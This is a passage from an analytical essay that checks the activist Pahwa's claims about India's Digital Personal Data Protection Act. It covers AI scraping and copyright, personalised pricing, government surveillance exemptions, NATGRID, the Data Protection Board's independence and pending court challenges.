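Pahwa also argues that late rules benefit the companies that ignored the problem. He said on the panel that OpenAI and Google let websites opt out of scraping for AI only in mid-2023, when ChatGPT and Google's first chatbot, Bard, were already running. Newcomers now face restrictions that the leaders avoided. According to Pahwa, India has responded by lowering protection for everybody so that its own companies can catch up. As evidence, he said the government was considering a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. He called the exception "legitimizing a theft".

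His order of events is correct, and Google's opt-out came even later than he said, in September 2023. But he was wrong about the direction of government policy. Two months before the panel, a committee under the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade had published *One Nation, One License, One Payment* (DPIIT, 2025). The committee rejected such an exception, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk in *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025). It proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI developers use works without asking but require them to pay royalties. Bansal (2025) reported in MediaNama, in *MeitY Backs Mandatory AI Copyright Licensing*, that the IT ministry supported compulsory licensing.

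Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India* records that Nasscom, the technology industry's main association, dissented from within the committee and asked for a text and data mining exception with an opt-out. The think tank Takshashila, in *Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* (2026), supported the same approach for publicly accessible data and argued that the compulsory licence would stall innovation and fail creators. An opt-out would give writers more choice than the committee's plan, under which they would be paid but could not refuse the use of their work.

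None of these proposals is law. The committee's second paper was due in February 2026 and was still unpublished in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

A court has given early scrapers some of the protection that Pahwa feared the government would give them. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in 2026 the Delhi High Court refused an interim injunction. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call this the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright. The court took the provisional view that an existing copyright exception could cover commercial training. Chaitanya Verma, in *Has "private use" become an AI safe harbour?*, considers this view more consequential than the refusal. According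 to Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court also said that developing language models would become unviable if developers needed licences from many sources.

Pahwa treats scraping as a violation of both copyright and privacy, but a win for OpenAI in ANI's copyright case would not settle whether it may process the personal data of people in ANI's stories. If OpenAI eventually has to pay ANI, those people will receive nothing and will have no new right to object.

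### Personalised pricing

Pahwa often uses pricing as an example of the harm that all this data can do. He told the panel that companies that know a lot about a customer can work out when she is vulnerable and charge her more. He asked the audience to imagine a man and a woman who each book an Uber to the same place in Delhi at one in the morning, and suggested that the woman might see a higher fare because she is in greater danger. He offered no evidence that Uber does this.

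His other example, which he presented as fact, was that the grocery delivery company Zepto had charged iPhone users more. The evidence is thin. NDTV's *Bengaluru Woman Finds Zepto Price Difference For Android And iPhone Users* reported that a customer compared two phones and found the same 500 grams of grapes at ₹65 on Android and ₹146 on an iPhone. Asianet Newsable's *Zepto charging iPhone users more* reported that other people had checked and found no difference, and that one thought the comparison had mixed the app's discount mode with its normal mode. Zepto had not responded at that point.

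After reports of higher cab fares on iPhones, the consumer affairs minister ordered an inquiry, according to Moneylife's *Price Manipulation by Apps*. The consumer protection authority sent notices to Uber and its Indian rival Ola in January 2025. Ola denied setting fares by phone type, Priyadarshini (2025) reported in *Ola Denies Claims of Differential Pricing Based on Phone Models*.

Even if the Zepto story is true, it only weakly supports Pahwa's larger point. An app can guess that iPhone owners have more money from the type of phone alone, but in the taxi example it would have to detect fear or danger. The Act would not clearly prevent either practice. A customer who agrees to let an app use her data to set prices has given her consent, and no provision requires the price to be fair.

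### Accountability instead of consent

Some critics conclude that the law should rely less on consent. Subhashis Banerjee, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, criticised the 2022 draft for relying on it too heavily. Banerjee (2023), in *Gaps in data protection*, argues that consent often presents a "false choice", because refusing a widely used service can cause real hardship, and that ordinary people cannot judge the risks of complicated systems. He would still ask for consent, but would hold companies responsible for what they do with data whether or not people have consented. The lawyer Rahul Matthan made a similar case in 2017, in Founding Fuel's *Consent isn't enough to protect data. We need accountability*. The Srikrishna committee rejected proposals to replace consent with stronger duties, according to Abraham (2018), in *Lining up the data on the Srikrishna Privacy Draft Bill*.

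Pahwa is closer to this view than his language suggests. He says that the issue "boils down to choice", but the safeguards he demands before training are a form of accountability, because they would bind the developer whatever users had agreed to. One of his examples also shows the limits of individual choice. He warned that people who connect an AI agent to their WhatsApp and email expose their friends' messages as well as their own to a program that attackers can trick into leaking them. The friends have no choice in this, and his closing advice to the audience, that awareness is the only protection left, would not help them.

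Narendran disputes the premise that the Act depends so heavily on consent. In the Carnegie India podcast *Data, AI, and the Laws Trying to Keep Up*, Singh and Narendran (2026) discuss the many exemptions and other legal grounds that let organisations process data without consent. If Narendran is right, better consent forms would change less than Pahwa hopes, because much processing would never involve a form.

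The Srikrishna draft would have offered some protection in these cases by requiring anyone who processed personal data to do so fairly, reasonably and with respect for the person's privacy, with or without consent. A customer could have used that duty to challenge the late-night taxi fare. The DPDP Act contains no such general duty, and Narendran doubts that its enforcement provisions could cope with large-scale misuse.

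## Government exemptions and the Data Protection Board

Pahwa thinks a privacy law has to bind the government as well as companies. He argued this most fully in *Power over privacy* (Pahwa, 2019), a December 2019 Times of India article about the bill the government had just introduced. He based his argument on two data leaks and concluded that India needed a strong law and an independent regulator that could penalise even government officials.

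The first was in the Philippines, where a hacking group, LulzSec Pilipinas, published 340 GB of voter data from the election commission in March 2016. The country's privacy regulator found that the commission had broken the Data Privacy Act and recommended prosecuting its chairman. Pahwa wrote that nobody had acted on this by the end of 2019, because the regulator could only recommend a prosecution. He added that the leaks had continued, citing a searchable website with the details of over 55 million voters, which he dated to April 2019. He probably has the year wrong, because a site like that appeared in April 2016, a few weeks after the hack. The two leaks he describes may therefore be the same one.

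Indian government departments themselves put Aadhaar-related records online in 2017 and 2018, with names, addresses, bank account numbers and sometimes caste, religion or details of a pregnancy. The Centre for Internet and Society, a research group, estimated that this exposed 130 to 135 million people. The authority that runs Aadhaar confirmed that 210 government websites had made such data public. No official faced any penalty, and India had no data protection law or regulator at the time.

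The Philippine case supports Pahwa's demand for stronger powers, since the Philippines had a statute and a regulator willing to rule against a public body, yet nobody was prosecuted. But it also suggests a limit to his remedy, because criminal charges usually need a prosecutor, however independent the privacy regulator is.

The DPDP Act would deal with the Aadhaar leak better than Pahwa might have expected in 2019. From May 2027, a welfare department that fails to secure people's bank details could face a penalty of up to ₹250 crore, whereas he put the maximum for the state under the 2019 bill at ₹15 crore. However, penalties go into the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account, so a central ministry would in effect pay its own government. The Act also creates no criminal offences, and its penalties for a leak fall on the department, not the official responsible.

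### What changed between 2018 and 2023

In 2019 Pahwa cited parts of the Srikrishna draft as the better standard, though he had attacked the draft the year before. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* (Surya, 2023), a brief for legislators, compares the state exemptions in the successive texts. Pahwa's article describes the changes to the regulator.

| | Srikrishna draft, 2018 | 2019 bill | DPDP Act, 2023 |
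|---|---|---|---|
| Test for use of data by security agencies | Authorised by law, under a legal procedure, and "necessary and proportionate" | Government could exempt an agency where "necessary or expedient", subject to procedure, safeguards and oversight | Government can exempt an agency by notification, with no procedure or safeguards required |
| Who selects the regulator | The Chief Justice or another Supreme Court judge, the Cabinet Secretary and an independent expert | Government officials | The government, advised by committees of officials and experts it chooses |
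| What the regulator may do | Make regulations and decide which data is sensitive | Make regulations, but the government decides which data is sensitive and can give it binding directions | Investigate, issue directions and impose penalties, but not make rules |

Pahwa was right that the 2019 bill dropped the "necessary and proportionate" condition, but he did not mention that the bill still required safeguards and oversight. The final Act dropped those too, so it limits state access less than the bill he criticized.

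Two of Pahwa's other complaints no longer apply. The 2019 bill let ministers give the regulator binding directions on security grounds, but the Act gives them no such power over the Board. The bill also let the government take non-personal data from companies, which he saw as a seizure of their intellectual property, but the Act covers only personal data.

The government must still meet the "necessary and proportionate" test under the Puttaswamy judgment, even though those words were removed from the legislation. But a citizen who thinks an exempted agency has gone too far will have to bring a constitutional case, since the Board cannot enforce a condition that the Act does not contain.

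### One request for a user's data

Rule 23 lets the government obtain data from a company, and Section 17(2)(a) exempts an agency from the Act when it uses that data. Neither provision applies until May 2027.

Suppose an intelligence agency then wants the travel history of a woman who uses a taxi app. Under the Act and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), a request on security grounds would work like this:

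1. The central government exempts the agency by notification. It can do so in the interests of sovereignty, state security, foreign relations or public order, or to prevent incitement to related crimes. One notification can cover all the agency's later work.
2. The government or the head of the agency designates an officer to make requests.
3. The officer tells the taxi company to hand over the woman's records by a deadline.
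4. If disclosing the request is likely to harm India's sovereignty or security, the government can forbid the company to tell her, or anyone else, without the officer's written permission.
5. The company sends the records. The Act then places no limit on how long the agency keeps them or what it combines them with. If the agency passes them to the central government, the Act does not apply there either.

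The company will probably still have the records even if the woman has closed her account. The one-year retention rule exists for the purposes listed in the Seventh Schedule to the Rules, the same list that sets out when the government may demand data. Long retention therefore helps the state as well as the hackers Pahwa worries about.

Pahwa told The Federal that under Rule 23 people have no right to be informed and that there are "no warrants, and no judicial scrutiny". He is right about warrants in this example, because the Rule does not require the officer to go to a judge, give reasons or submit the request to anyone independent. But the Rule also covers requests made to carry out functions under other laws. For those requests, the official must be authorised by the law in question, which may have its own safeguards.

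Pahwa is mostly right about notice. Nobody has to tell the woman, though the company could if there were no secrecy order. Section 11 generally lets her ask which other organisations have received her data, but she loses that right if the agency requested the data in writing to prevent or investigate an offence or a cyber incident. She might get an answer about a security request that involved no offence and no secrecy order, but an intelligence agency would presumably ask for the order.

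She could afterwards petition a High Court or the Supreme Court to review the request, but she would first have to find out about it.

Rule 23 does add to surveillance, as Pahwa says, but Indian agencies already have other powers to demand data, including under the Information Technology Act. The News Minute's *Data Protection Rules, 2025* points out that the Rule mirrors Section 36 of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which allows the government to call for information only "for the purposes of this Act". A company might therefore be able to challenge the Rule on a narrower ground than privacy, by arguing that collecting intelligence is not a purpose of a data protection law.

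The exemption in Section 17(2)(a) is harder to defend than the power to demand data. Economic Laws Practice (2026), an Indian law firm, contrasts it with Section 17(1), which covers criminal investigations among other things. Police who rely on Section 17(1) can skip notice and consent but must still keep the data secure. An exempted intelligence agency has no such duty under the Act, and it is hard to see how lifting that duty helps national security. If hackers stole the woman's travel history from the agency, the Board could not hear her complaint, because the agency would not have breached the Act. The government must lay the Rules before Parliament, but not the notifications that exempt agencies.

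Even departments without an exemption have a lot of freedom in how they use personal data. In 2019 Pahwa objected to a clause that let the state process data for any function authorised by law, and Section 7 of the Act has a very similar one. The state may also reuse data from one benefit scheme in another, and it need not erase data when the original purpose ends. Surya warns that an agency could use the security exemption to combine records held across government into a "360-degree profile" of a citizen.

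### NATGRID

Pahwa connects state surveillance to AI through the National Intelligence Grid (NATGRID), which security agencies use to share data. On the India Today panel in February 2026, the lawyer Niharika Karanjawala found some hope in a public backlash that made the doorbell company Ring end a partnership with a security firm. Pahwa answered that he did not expect NATGRID to be cancelled soon. He called it "the biggest privacy nightmare when it comes to AI" and said it takes data from all public and private sources without consent.

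He did not list those sources or explain what AI does in the system. The government proposed NATGRID after the 2008 Mumbai attacks so that agencies could search separate databases, such as those holding travel, tax and bank records. These records would reveal a great deal about a person, but they do not cover "all" sources. His description is difficult to check because the government exempted NATGRID from the Right to Information Act in 2011.

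The "necessary and proportionate" condition in Pahwa's 2019 article is a better test here than consent, which is unsuitable because an agency cannot ask a suspect for permission to investigate him. The condition would make the government explain why it needs to search everyone's records to find a few suspects. If ministers exempt the agencies that use NATGRID, the DPDP Act will not require that explanation.

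### The case against the Board

In his interview with The Federal, Pahwa called the Data Protection Board structurally weak and doubted that it could be independent. He gave four main reasons.

As Pahwa says, the government appoints every member of the Data Protection Board. Under the ministry's Rules, three senior civil servants and two experts recommend a chairperson, while two civil servants and two experts recommend the other members. The government chooses the experts, and no judge has to be involved. Pahwa adds that officials from any government body are eligible, and the Act does not exclude them.

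The length of the term may matter more, because members serve for two years and can be reappointed, so a member who wants a second term has a reason not to upset the ministry. Surya notes that members of India's competition regulator serve five years, and that the Supreme Court warned in 2019 that short, renewable terms give the executive more influence over tribunals. Access Now adds that the government will often be a party to the Board's cases. Members do have some protection, since the government can remove them only on listed grounds and after a hearing, and it cannot cut their pay during a term.

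Pahwa objects that a Board of four members will oversee the privacy of 1.4 billion people. Clyde & Co's *Decrypting India's Data Protection Regime* (2025) counts the chairperson among the four, but the ministry has advertised for a chairperson and four others. Either way, the Board's capacity depends mainly on its staff. Britain managed for decades with a single Information Commissioner and a large office. The better objection is that the Board needs the government's approval to hire anyone and, under the Rules, borrows staff from government bodies.

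Pahwa is right that only the government can make rules under the Act. The Board can publish technical standards for consent managers and give binding directions to a particular company, but it could not, for example, set a rule for all AI developers on when a post counts as "made publicly available". The Board can also summon witnesses, inspect documents and impose large penalties, so Global Voices goes too far in calling it "largely toothless".

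**Access to the courts.** Pahwa says users must go to the Board before they can approach a court. The Act is stricter, because a user must first complain to the company, which has up to ninety days to respond, and Section 39 bars civil courts from hearing any matter the Board can decide. The Board then has six months to complete an inquiry, and can extend this by up to three months at a time. Either side has sixty days to appeal to the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal, which should try to decide within another six months. A further appeal goes to the Supreme Court. Even without extensions, a case could take about seventeen months from the first complaint to the tribunal's decision. Users can still file constitutional petitions, but these are a poor substitute for an ordinary claim against a company.

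As Clyde & Co explain, the Board apparently cannot award compensation to users who win their complaints. The Act also repeals the section of the Information Technology Act under which people could claim compensation from companies that failed to protect sensitive data. The 2019 bill would have given users a right to compensation. The Board can fine a company only if it finds the violation "significant". The maximum fine is ₹200 crore for failing to report a data breach and ₹50 crore for most other violations, which would include using someone's data without a legal basis. A user who files a frivolous complaint risks a penalty of up to ₹10,000.

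### The government's defence and Srikrishna's criticism

The government's answer on independence is the statutory requirement that the Board "shall function as an independent body". A court could rely on that requirement if a minister interfered in a case, but the requirement does not change who appoints the members or approves the staff.

The government mostly defends the exemptions by saying that the Act strikes a balance. In an answer published by the Parliament of India, it says that the Act "recognizes the need to process personal data for lawful purposes" and also gives individuals rights. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, argued more specifically when the bill was before Parliament in August 2023 that officials cannot stop to ask for consent after an earthquake or while chasing a criminal, and that the EU's data protection law has more exemptions than India's.

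Vaishnaw's examples do not require a power to exempt an agency from the whole Act. Section 7 already allows processing without consent in disasters and epidemics, and Section 17(1) covers criminal investigations. Comparing the number of exemptions is also less useful than comparing their breadth. Economic Laws Practice points out that EU countries can limit data rights only through legislation that specifies the purpose, the kinds of data and the safeguards.

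A better defence is that intelligence work requires secrecy and that other democracies exempt it too. Britain's data protection law has a similar exemption for national security. But Surya explains that a separate British law regulates the agencies' use of bulk personal datasets, and that a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's warrant for that use. The Srikrishna committee had a similar arrangement in mind for India. It was willing to exempt security agencies from most of the data protection law, though not from the requirements for fair processing and security safeguards, and it expected a separate law, which India has not passed, to set the other limits.

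IAPP's *Retired justice calls out DPDPB government exemption* (2023) reports that in July 2023 Srikrishna said the later bill's exemptions caused him "great concern" and that it gave "too much margin to the government". He also asked for an independent data protection authority. Several members of Parliament criticised the exemptions during the debate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained*, but Parliament passed them. Srikrishna's criticism is useful support for Pahwa because the two men started from different positions, with Srikrishna defending a draft that Pahwa had attacked.

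### Challenges in court

Petitioners have taken several of these objections to court. In February 2026, the Delhi High Court asked the government to respond to a public interest petition against the state exemptions and the provisions on the Board. Chakravarty (2026) writes in *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law* that the petitioners rely on the Puttaswamy judgment and argue that the Act makes enforcement depend on the executive. Another petition, described in Article 14's *The Data Protection Act Is Critical for Privacy*, challenges Section 17(2), the secrecy power in Rule 23 and the selection committee for the Board. The petitioners argue that a government-dominated committee should not choose the people who judge cases against the government.

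The exemption is most vulnerable on proportionality. It has a basis in statute, and national security is a legitimate aim, so the dispute will be about whether the government needs so broad a power. Economic Laws Practice argue that the Act shows a narrower exemption is possible, because Section 17(1) keeps the duty to secure data. The government could reply that Section 17(2)(a) lets it grant exemptions but doesn't require it to, and that each notification might be narrow. A court could accept this and wait for the first notification, especially as the section is not yet in force.

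The change to the Right to Information Act is already in force, which makes it easier to challenge now. The Supreme Court has been hearing petitions against it, and Roy's *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* reports that the judges spoke of a careful balance between privacy and the right to information. On 27 October 2026 the court took up another petition, which also raises press freedom. The court asked the government to respond to a request to suspend the challenged provisions, according to Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026) reported that the court would hear the new petition with the pending ones on 17 November.
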